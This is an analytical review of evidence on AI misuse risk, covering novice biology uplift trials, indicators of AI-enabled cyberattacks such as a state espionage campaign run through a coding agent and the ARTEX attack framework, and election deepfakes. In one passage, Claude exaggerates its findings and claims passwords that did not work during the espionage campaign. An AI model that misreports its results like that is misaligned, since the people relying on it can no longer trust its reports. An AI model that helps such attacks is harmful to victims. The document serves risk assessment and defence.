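*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far bigger trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed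 all three core tasks, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters, having no effect, or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, which would have given the trial 90% power. Because so few people finished, it had much less. If AI had raised the true success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If AI had raised it to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. These results make a very large effect unlikely, but a near-doubling remains plausible.

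Other measures in the same trial mostly favoured AI:

- On one basic skill, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, just short of significance. Among people who attended nearly every session the figures were 80% and 63%, and that difference was significant.
- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely on a typical one, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered.

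"AI gave novices no significant help" and "AI helped novices at almost every step" both accurately describe this trial, but "AI does not help novices" would be inaccurate.

### How the design shapes the answer

| Trial | Time for each person | What people produced | Safeguards on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Up to 80 hours over seven weeks | Written plan | On |
| OpenAI | About 3 hours | Written answers | Off for biologists, on for students |
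| Anthropic, 2025 | Up to two days | Written plan | Off |
| Hong and colleagues | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks | Laboratory work | Safety filters off |

Most warnings, including Amodei's, are about novices, because there are so many more of them than experts. But experts may gain more from a given model, since they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. In OpenAI's trial, biologists gained more than students, but they also had a version of GPT-4 that never refused, so we can't tell whether their training or their model made the difference.

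There is still little evidence about how much AI models help experts. For Opus 4, Anthropic relied partly on one specialist who questioned the model for two days and thought it unlikely to help experts to a worrying degree. METR notes that trials with expert teams would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at something new is harder to define. The lack of evidence matters because all five worrying cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026 involved scientists, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*.

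**Paper or laboratory.** Written tasks suit chatbots, which are good at producing complete and well-organised text. OpenAI suspected that some of the increase in completeness it measured came from people with GPT-4 writing more down. Opus 4 was available in both the Anthropic and Active Site trials. People with access to it scored two and a half times as high on paper in the Anthropic trial, but the Active Site trial found no detectable difference in finishing the laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also found that AI gave novices a large advantage, on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Results from written work therefore support claims about planning, not about laboratory work.

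Short trials can exaggerate uplift, because a control group with more time might have found the same information. They can also understate it, because people need practice with a new tool. Real attackers could take months. Active Site's eight-week trial was long for this kind of research, yet most participants ran out of time or gave up, and nobody knows whether the AI group's lead at the intermediate steps would have led to more finished work with more time.

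As with AISI's tests of Astra, a trial with safeguards off measures what a model can do, while a trial with them on better indicates what the public would get from it. RAND's teams complained that one chatbot was hard to use even as a research assistant, so their result reflects its refusals as much as its knowledge. People often quote one kind of result as if it were the other.

Even a well-designed trial can overstate or understate the real threat. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But its participants were students working for an hourly wage, and 40% of those with AI never showed the models a picture of their work. People who used the models more did no better. METR therefore treats trials as the best single source of evidence, but not as a replacement for the others.

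### "It was all on the internet already"

Both trials of early 2024 supported this reply. One RAND team was pleased that a chatbot had led it to a dangerous toxin, but the toxin had a Wikipedia page. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how much dangerous material a quick search turned up. They concluded that something other than a lack of information was probably holding attackers back, since biological attacks are still very rare. RAND counted 36 among some 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years.

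The reply that the information is already public is strong against a single alarming chatbot answer, but weaker against a trial whose control group also has the internet. Anthropic's control group could read the same public pages as the other group but scored 25%, compared with 63%. Besides finding a fact, people have to recognise which of several contradictory pages is right and know what to do when something fails. The same was true of SATAN, a 1995 tool that collected security flaws that were already public.

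### "Nobody learns laboratory work from a chatbot"

The other reply is that biology depends on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by doing and can hardly put into words. Active Site's main result seemed to confirm this. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see how something was done.

Later work has complicated this. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND. They looked at a task that began with a choice people could make at a computer, before touching any equipment. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who got that far as choosing correctly. Twelve finished the task, so most seemed to have failed in the lab work.

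But many of the 56 had requested several options, with the right ones among them. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong ones in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded, which raises the success rate at the bench from 21% to as much as 41%. The models had often given bad advice. (Completing this task was also the one step out of 22 where the AI group had trailed the internet group.)

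If better advice had put all 60 on the right path, and they had succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who chose it, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That is an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Manual skill was also an obstacle, since 17 of those 29 failed.

The trial also surprised believers in tacit knowledge because more than half of each group mastered a basic skill that the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also from SecureBio, argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, claiming that models could already guide motivated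 users. RAND published their paper a year after its own null result, but they relied on examples, which cannot show what the same users would have managed without a model.

### Why a result expires

Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of Active Site's study. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, after a team of four had spent over a year and $1.9 million on the project. Nine months later, Rodriguez and colleagues reported that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled the participants, and handled badly worded questions better. They checked the models' advice but did not watch new novices follow it. Even so, Active Site's result cannot be carried over to 2026 models.

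A finding of no uplift goes out of date faster than a finding of uplift. Later models rarely have less knowledge than earlier ones, so if Opus 4 helped people plan in 2025, its successors with their safeguards off very probably do too. But a model's failure to help is no evidence that a newer one won't. People still quote RAND's 2024 finding in arguments about chatbots in general, though it concerned two models from the summer of 2023.

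METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using quicker tests for each model in between. This schedule only works for closed models, because their makers can still tighten the safeguards after a bad result.

The period covered by Amodei's warning ended in July 2026. By then, planning trials had found that AI helped substantially. The best laboratory evidence came from models available at the start of that period, and it was too imprecise to rule out a doubling. The evidence neither confirmed nor refuted his warning that AI would supply all the missing pieces.

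Forecasters had expected a clearer answer. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site result. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would succeed with the internet and 27% with AI. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%. After seeing the result, the group expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026. They made that forecast before anyone had traced so many of the failures to bad advice, so it may well be too low.

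## Looking for the threat in actual use

Trials and benchmarks show what people could do with a model, but not whether attackers have started using it. Criminals may ignore a new tool for years if their old ones are still profitable. Researchers can best measure adoption in hacking, because hackers break into computer systems every day, while biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to count.

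To show that many attackers, not just one, have adopted a capability, researchers need an indicator, a quantity they measure the same way over time. Six indicators are useful, but each can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

| Indicator | If attackers adopt AI | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of confirmed incidents | Rises | Investigators check for AI more often, or define it more loosely |
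| AI-linked malware on victims' machines | Rises | The security company gains customers or gets better at recognising such files |
| Time from break-in to spread | Falls | Criminals buy passwords and ready-made tools, or defenders evict slow intruders |
| Share of known flaws that attackers exploit | Rises | A flood of trivial flaws pushes it down, and closer monitoring pushes it up |
| Cost per successful attack | Falls | Targets are weaker, or criminals use stolen accounts |
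| Low-skilled actors achieving high-skilled results | More common | Novices rent tools that experts wrote |

Suppose criminals use AI in half of all break-ins, but investigators can prove it in one in ten of those cases. The measured share of break-ins involving AI is then 5%. If investigators improve and can prove it in one in five, the measured share doubles to 10%, although criminals use AI no more than before.

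The average time intruders take to spread from the first machine can fall because defenders improved, even if no intruder got faster. Suppose five intruders would take 10, 20, 30, 60 and 180 minutes, an average of an hour. If defenders learn to remove anyone still on the first machine after 90 minutes, the slowest intruder never spreads and drops out of the statistics, and the average falls to 30 minutes.

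Attackers' costs and skill are the hardest indicators to observe. Criminals don't disclose what they spend, so cost figures mostly come from tests in which the testers choose the target. Investigators usually infer an attacker's skill from the attack itself, so a novice with a good tool can look like an expert. A rise in any one indicator is therefore weak evidence. Changes in two indicators together are much stronger evidence, unless some other single cause could explain both.

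### Malware on real machines

The oldest field data are in Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, then searched for them in records from its customers' machines between December 2024 and June 2025. It found 12 of them, or 3%.

Most of the rest were prototypes like PromptLock, files that companies had submitted to test their own defences, or ordinary malware that borrowed the name of an AI product. Some of the prototypes demanded that ransom be sent to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money. Counts of AI-linked files in public collections therefore consist mostly of researchers' work.

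Even the figure of 12 overstates the role of AI. Seven were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that several researchers think was partly written with a language model. Unit 42 thought that seven versions in six days suggested AI-assisted development, but a programmer can build seven versions of a program in an afternoon. The most widespread of the 12 was a fake recipe app, found at more than 50 organisations.

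The 3% could also greatly understate how many attackers use AI. Unit 42 searched for exact copies of files, and that kind of search misses a file if even one character has changed. If criminals had AI rewrite their malware for every victim, none of it would match a file in a public collection. An AI agent that runs on the attacker's own computer and logs in with a stolen password may leave no malware behind, so AI-assisted break-ins could be common even if AI-written malware is rare.

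Unit 42 also reported that Palo Alto Networks' products had blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. The company sells those products, and it cannot count malware that they failed to recognise.

### The espionage campaign and its critics

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

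Critics objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies would need to look for the same intruder in their own networks. Some suspected marketing. Critics also pointed out that the attackers had used ordinary, freely available hacking tools. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. It also corrected a statement that the AI had made thousands of requests per second to say that it had made thousands in all, often several per second.

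The missing traces are a good reason to treat the 80 to 90% figure as Anthropic's own estimate. They give much less reason to doubt that the campaign happened, since a company gains little from inventing a case of spies successfully using its product.

Anthropic later compared this group with other attackers in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), counting the techniques each had used Claude for. The spies used 30. Dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many, and several low-risk ones used more. The spies' techniques were old, as the critics had said, but their agent linked the steps of an attack together and decided for itself what to do next, which a list of techniques would not show.

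### A year of banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up ratings of how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

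Most users wanted help with preparation, and about 69% used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, but those had the highest average scores. In the second half of the year, users asked for somewhat less help with building tools and more with tasks done after breaking in, such as listing the accounts on a network.

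This is better evidence of adoption than the malware samples because Anthropic could see what people asked for. It also showed that an attacker's technical ability was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, and that more low- and mid-skilled users were asking for help with live operations.

But the rise from 33% to 56% has several possible causes. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A more capable model could also raise the scores of users who hadn't changed their behaviour, because the model's contribution is part of the score. The sample of 832 accounts includes only banned ones that Anthropic could describe in enough detail. A long session with an agent leaves more to describe than a few questions to a chatbot, so the selection may favour the more alarming cases.

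The score doesn't measure success either. By design, an account can score highly without any known victim. That makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate first, but the result can't show that low-skilled people were succeeding at expert attacks.

### "Machine speed is a lie"

By September 2026, the evidence that attackers had adopted AI was still thin enough for an expert to dismiss it. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017 and later criticised the paper behind the 80% ransomware figure, did so in *Machine Speed is a lie*, an essay on his site, MalwareTech. He rejected security companies' claims that AI had brought attacks up to "machine speed" and that only AI could stop them.

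Worms had spread without human help since 1988, he wrote, and automated break-in attempts had been routine on the internet for decades. People still did most of the work after the first break-in, but he thought a simple script could do it on most networks. Criminals hadn't bothered to write one because they were already succeeding without it. When they needed something new, they rented it from other criminals, which cost less than building it with AI and worked better.

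Hutchins supported this with a chart from the security company CrowdStrike. It showed average breakout time, which is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another one or to a more powerful account. He wrote that the time had been falling at a steady rate for years, since before generative AI. CrowdStrike's annual reports give these averages for criminal attacks:

| Year | Average breakout time | Change on the year before |
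|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 minutes | −40% |

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so only the first of these four falls came before it, and two years of data can't establish a steady trend. If that 14% fall had repeated every year, the average would have been about 53 minutes in 2025, not 29. Attackers therefore sped up more after ChatGPT than before it, which is the opposite of what Hutchins needed to show.

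That doesn't mean AI is the cause. The falls were steeper in 2023, when language models were still poor at hacking. Stolen passwords, better criminal tools and defenders who evict slow intruders could all have contributed. Hutchins was right that CrowdStrike had offered little evidence for AI's role. Similarly, according to Milburn (2026), a Palo Alto Networks report on more than 750 incidents found that the time attackers took to steal data had fallen from five hours to about 72 minutes. The report says only that AI may be contributing.

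Hutchins based his cost estimate on AISI's test of Mythos Preview, which finished a simulated attack on a weakly defended company in 3 of 10 attempts. He put the price of an attempt at $2,500 to $12,500, or roughly $8,000 to $42,000 per success. He wrote that a criminal could hire several people for that money.

He allowed that he might be wrong. The heading of his section on adoption ended with "at least not yet", and he promised to be the first to raise the alarm if major AI attacks arrived.

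Some contrary evidence was already public. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that on 19 August American agencies had warned of an "active threat" to the controllers that run pumps and other industrial equipment. The attackers had used AI to write scripts that exploited known flaws. But the agencies described reconnaissance and preparation, and did not describe any attack run by an AI agent.

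### Autumn 2026

This changed with ARTEX, a free program that uses a language model to test a network's defences by attacking it. Its developer released it in July. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces an FBI alert of 13 November, which dated malicious use to August at the latest and listed victims in finance, government, energy, healthcare and other sectors. In South Korea, attackers who wanted money had stolen the personal details of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

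IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026) reports that, according to Microsoft, a group aligned with China also used ARTEX to automate attacks. The group abused credentials from a cloud backup service. According to the FBI, attackers then tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 of the service's customers.

The FBI wrote that ARTEX let people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once. This is the sixth indicator in the table, and the claim is plausible, but the alert gives no count of such people. It also mentions intrusions that reached privileged access in under three hours. That time can't be compared with CrowdStrike's average of 29 minutes, because the FBI starts the clock when the attacker picks a target and CrowdStrike starts it after the break-in.

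On 8 October, the developer took ARTEX off GitHub, where people had been downloading it. This made little difference, because others had copies. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that an ARTEX control panel was openly visible at 8,427 internet addresses, only 831 of which had appeared before the takedown.

With a count like this, nobody has to guess whether AI was involved. But security researchers and testers also run ARTEX, as ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out, so the count doesn't give the number of attackers. The same panel can also appear at several addresses over time, and careful criminals hide theirs. The FBI's alert reported just over 1,600 visible panels in early November. The two counts probably differ in method as well as date, since one adds up every address seen since June.

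**Japan.** The most dramatic numbers came from the regulator that collects reports of personal data breaches. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives its totals for unauthorised access, from which the daily rates follow:

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3 |
| April to August 2026 | 961 | 6 |
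| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The rate rose fivefold between September and early October. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by Nippon.com staff, says that many of the attacks used AI tools. The regulator's totals can't confirm this, because they include all reports of unauthorised access, whatever the method.

A single break-in can also produce many reports. On 13 November attackers hit KARTE, a service that Japanese companies use to distribute information, and the breach affected about 2,200 of those companies. If they all reported it, this one attack would add more reports to the total than the whole previous fiscal year did. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a separate survey by the MM Research Institute, which found that breaches at such shared providers stayed below ten a month until the summer and reached 52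 in November.

That explanation covers only part of the rise. The survey counted 237 breaches in November, and 185 of them were not at shared providers. The institute also thought that attackers were singling out these providers as AI developed, so AI may have helped cause the breaches that inflate the count. Companies may also report more readily once breaches are in the news. The increase is too large and sudden to dismiss, but how much of it is due to AI is unknown.

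*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post by Britain's NCSC, announced a "marked rise" in attacks using agentic frameworks since September. According to Martin, the NCSC named ARTEX as the framework getting the most attention, and attackers had reportedly used it in October to break into European Commission systems. Three days before the post, Whitehouse (2026) described the activity in *CTO at NCSC Summary* as low in sophistication but high in volume and pace.

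On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI attack frameworks in general. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors. The title uses "super intelligence" because a presidential order tells agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence". The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

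None of these agencies published what share of the incidents it handled involved AI, which would be the most useful figure. Their warnings are also not entirely independent, because most concern the same program and the agencies read one another's alerts. Still, British incident handlers, American investigators and Microsoft watch different victims, and within about a month they all reported attackers using these tools. That is strong evidence that attackers had adopted AI agents.

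### Broken malware and a steady 1.4%

Findings from November seem to contradict the warnings. Selena Larson, a researcher at the email-security company Proofpoint, told a conference in Dublin on 11 November that the idea of AI making attackers better, faster and stronger was "marketing nonsense". *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that Proofpoint often found AI-written malware that didn't work. One gang was known for convincing emails that impersonated American government bodies. After it began using AI, its messages stopped matching their subject lines and some were blank. Attackers also used AI to write code to exploit a set of browser flaws that came to light in August, but the code was unreliable and easy to spot.

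Larson's examples are evidence of adoption, since all of these attackers were using AI. They also bear on the quality of attacks, but worse attacks can still be profitable. If each attempt cost the extortion gang in the earlier example a tenth as much, its success rate could fall from 2% to 0.2% without raising its cost per success. Larson herself said that AI had increased the speed and scale of campaigns.

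Collections of known AI attacks also contain too many poorly made ones, because of how analysts find them. Analysts recognise AI in a phishing email most easily when it has made mistakes, and an AI-written message without mistakes looks like one from a competent human.

The other finding comes from VulnCheck, a company that tracks which software flaws attackers use. By mid-November it had counted more than 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026, over twice the 2025 total, and it attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

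The threat can grow even when the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays steady. If that share stays at 1.4% while the total doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 flaws, the number exploited rises from 700 to 1,400, and a company that has to repair each of them has twice the urgent work.

The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit is a poor indicator, because AI affects both the number recorded and the number exploited. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that one Unit 42 system confirmed 14,090 flaws in free software in two months, almost all of them previously unreported. Each such flaw that is recorded but not exploited lowers the share, even if attackers are more active than before. Attackers have also had little time to exploit flaws recorded in autumn, so the share for 2026 may still rise. The number of exploited flaws is more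 informative, though it also rises when more people watch for exploitation.

### What was left of Hutchins's argument

Hutchins's claim that attackers had barely adopted AI went out of date fastest, and sooner than he expected. According to the FBI's timeline, criminals were already using ARTEX when he published, and within two months the agencies were describing AI-run intrusions in many countries. He may still have described his own observations accurately, since he had long experience of studying criminals' systems and nobody had yet published much about ARTEX.

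His explanation of why criminals weren't using AI holds up better than the claim that they weren't. He wrote that they take the easiest route and prefer a finished product to building their own. That kept most of them away from AI as long as they had to assemble an agent to use it in an attack, as the spies of 2025 did. Then somebody released a finished product for free, and the same preference gave them a reason to adopt it.

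The cost estimate is out of date. A later version of the same model finished AISI's test twice as often, which alone would halve the figure, and in December GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy, a much better protected network, for a median of $168. AISI had turned off Astra's safeguards, so criminals can't simply buy attacks at that price. They don't pay list prices either, because according to the NCSC they use cheap open models or illegal resellers. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports a laboratory test by the Dutch cyber agency in which ARTEX took over an outdated server for €2. That price covers one unpatched machine rather than a company's whole network, so it doesn't directly replace Hutchins's estimate.

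Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* found attackers relying on familiar methods in the first half of the year. The NCSC found the same in the autumn and added that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agentic frameworks attackers used were noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future ones might not be. According to ThreatRoundup, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

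The events of the autumn didn't settle whether AI had been speeding up attackers before 2026, but his best advice was to fix basic weaknesses whether or not attackers use AI.

### Why the evidence arrives late

An attack becomes evidence only after the victim notices it, an investigator works out what happened and somebody decides to publish. The delay can be long:

| Evidence | What it covers | Published |
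|---|---|---|
| 405 malware samples | Customers' machines up to June 2025 | August 2026 |
| 832 banned accounts | March 2025 to March 2026 | June 2026 |
| First FBI alert on ARTEX | Misuse since at least August 2026 | 13 November 2026 |
| NCSC post on agentic frameworks | A rise since September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |

The newest machine records in the malware study were 14 months old when it was published. If the length of hacking tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow about eightfold in 14 months. Unit 42's conclusion that malware authors had "not to date" solved the problem of getting past defences therefore applies only to the first half of 2025.

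Even a short delay matters when use is growing quickly. If the number of AI-assisted attacks doubled every month and reports ran three months late, the latest report would give an eighth of the current number. A reader who sees the phrase "we have not observed" should therefore check when the author's observations ended. For most of 2026, that date would have been several months earlier.

Delay can also make a rise look more sudden than it was. Once an agency publishes the signs of an attack, investigators recheck old cases and find more incidents. Some of the incidents found in November had probably been in records since August.

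### Why AI use is hard to prove

Victims have to infer from the results of an attack whether the attacker used AI. The FBI's announcement of 5 December lists signs of an AI agent, such as very quick decisions, rapid changes to failed requests and immediate use of any password it finds. ARTEX also sometimes leaves its name in the traffic. But attackers can remove that name, and the FBI noted that they may alter such labels after their first look at a target. Speed isn't conclusive either, because an ordinary script can also be quick.

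Before an alert, investigators will miss AI use because they aren't looking for it. Afterwards, some will call any fast attack AI-enabled, and security companies have a commercial reason to agree. Measured adoption could then jump in the week of the alert even if attackers didn't change what they were doing.

The companies that run the models see the most misuse, but Anthropic can see only misuse of Claude, and nobody can see what criminals do with an open model on their own computers. If attackers are moving to open models, as the NCSC's account suggests, the best evidence will cover a shrinking part of the problem, and a fall in banned accounts could mean that criminals had gone elsewhere.

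A better indicator would be fairly easy to produce. Each quarter, an agency could draw a random sample of its incidents, examine every one for signs of AI in the same way, and publish how many had good evidence of AI, how many had good evidence against it, and how many were unclear. If 30 of 200 incidents showed AI, 50 clearly did not and 120 were unclear, AI's share would be between 15% and 75%. That range is very wide, but by repeating the exercise with the same method, the agency could show whether the number of cases with good evidence of AI was growing.

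## Tracing the steps from ability to harm

Attackers can adopt a new tool and still do little extra damage, because several steps have to succeed before a capability hurts anyone, and AI may make only one of them easier. A reader can list these steps in order and ask which one AI helps with. Uplift trials and the field indicators for cyberattacks each cover some of these steps, but a claim about harm depends on all of them.

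Synthetic text and video are a good test of this method. People have warned since 2019 that AI would fill politics with convincing fakes, and dozens of countries have held elections in that time.

### Listing the steps

The easiest way is to work backwards from the harm. Suppose someone claims that a fake video will decide an election. The video would have to change enough votes in a close race. For that to happen, voters would have to see it and believe it, and somebody would have to make it first. The chances in this table are invented.

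| Step | Chance | What holds it back | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a convincing fake | 1 | Skill and money | A great deal |
| Many voters see it | 0.1 | Limited attention, platforms' rules | Little |
| They believe it | 0.1 | Existing loyalties, journalists' checks | Something |
| It decides a close race | 0.01 | Few races are close, few voters are undecided | Almost nothing |

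Multiplying the four chances gives 0.0001, so one fake in 10,000 decides a race. Each chance applies only if the steps above it have happened. For example, the 0.1 for belief covers only fakes that many voters have seen.

If AI cuts the cost of a fake from $300 to $1, each fake still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, because fakes were not failing at the production stage. Improving a step raises that chance only to the extent that fakes were failing there. A tool that made every widely seen fake believable would multiply the chance by ten, while free production would leave it unchanged.

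### When the multiplication misleads

Cheaper production can still matter if it allows more attempts, as it did for the extortion gang in the earlier example. A group with $30,000 can afford 100 fakes at the old price and 30,000 at the new one.

| | Fakes made | Fakes many voters see | Chance that at least one decides the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 each | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| $1 each, no competition for attention | 30,000 | 3,000 | 95% |
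| $1 each, voters notice only 20 | 30,000 | 20 | 2% |

The 95% figure is absurd for an election, since voters have limited time and every fake competes for their attention with other fakes and real news. If the public will notice 20 political fakes in a campaign however many exist, a 300-fold fall in cost only doubles the risk. Anyone who argues from volume therefore needs to show that more attempts don't make each one less likely to succeed.

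The steps can also depend on one another. People share what they believe, so the fakes that spread furthest may be unusually convincing. If viewers believed half of the widely seen fakes, the overall rate would be 1 in 2,000. But widely seen fakes also attract journalists, and if viewers believed only one in fifty after reading their reports, the rate would be 1 in 50,000. In a laboratory, researchers choose which fakes people see, so the belief rate measured there reflects neither effect.

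An attacker can also raise several of these chances at once by releasing a fake two days before a close vote, when there is little time to correct it and a small shift could change the result. Multiplying averages from ordinary races and weeks would understate the danger of that fake.

### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was holding back the full model over "concerns about malicious applications" and releasing a much smaller one. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing.

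These fears were mostly about producing misleading text, which was already cheap. Russia's Internet Research Agency had paid hundreds of people to write posts by hand before the 2016 US election.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the February version was 8% of the full size and the May version about a quarter. A version half the full size came out in August and the complete model in November.

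OpenAI reported on the experiment in August. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter's summary of that report, OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions it had released and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Its research partners had found that GPT-2's text could be as credible as New York Times articles. In one Cornell survey, 72% of one group of readers judged a GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for a real Times article. By November, OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse.

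In August this was weak evidence about the full model, because the public had only had smaller versions, and the largest of those only briefly. The evidence became stronger with time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan listed GPT-2 among alarms that did not come true. They had also seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with its far more powerful successors.

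That score is fair for elections but harsh for spam and phishing. Criminals now write phishing emails with AI, and AI-written spam has flooded projects such as curl. OpenAI named the right uses, but several years early and for a model too weak to do them well. By the scoring used for the older warnings, its warnings about spam and phishing came true late, and the misleading news it feared had not disrupted an election.

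### The elections of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term risk and added that AI was amplifying them. The first alarming case came the same month, when New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the man who made the audio needed 20 minutes and $1. The political consultant who had hired him was fined $6 million. AI had made the audio cheap to produce but had not reduced the penalty for using it, and PolitiFact noted that the incident stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

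Researchers who counted AI fakes in the 2024 elections found few. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, identified 16 viral fakes in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It found almost no evidence that AI had affected the results, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major elections. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations that year and that none had built a viral audience.

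Meta and OpenAI stood to benefit from finding that the problem was small, and outsiders could not check their data. Meta's percentage is also a share of only the content that fact-checkers reviewed. But the Turing Institute had no such interest and reached a similar conclusion using a different method.

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of political AI use and found no deceptive intent in 39. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve the material rather than mislead anyone.

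Content similar to each of the 39 deceptive cases could have been made without AI for an estimated few hundred dollars or less. In the US election, the News Literacy Project found "cheap fakes", which use ordinary editing or hired actors, seven times as often as AI content. In Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes. One Indian clip made an opposition leader appear to predict his rival's victory by cutting out the word "not".

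They concluded that distribution is the hard part of an influence operation, and that false stories work mainly on people who already agree with them. They had predicted this before the elections, so they were also defending a position. Their cost estimates consider each fake separately. A thousand different fakes would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars without AI and almost nothing with it. That is a real change, but it matters only if the fakes can reach an audience.

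A database of known fakes also leaves out any that nobody spotted. This matters less for election fakes than for hacking, because a fake that reaches enough voters to matter will usually reach a journalist as well. Fakes shared in private messaging groups are the main exception.

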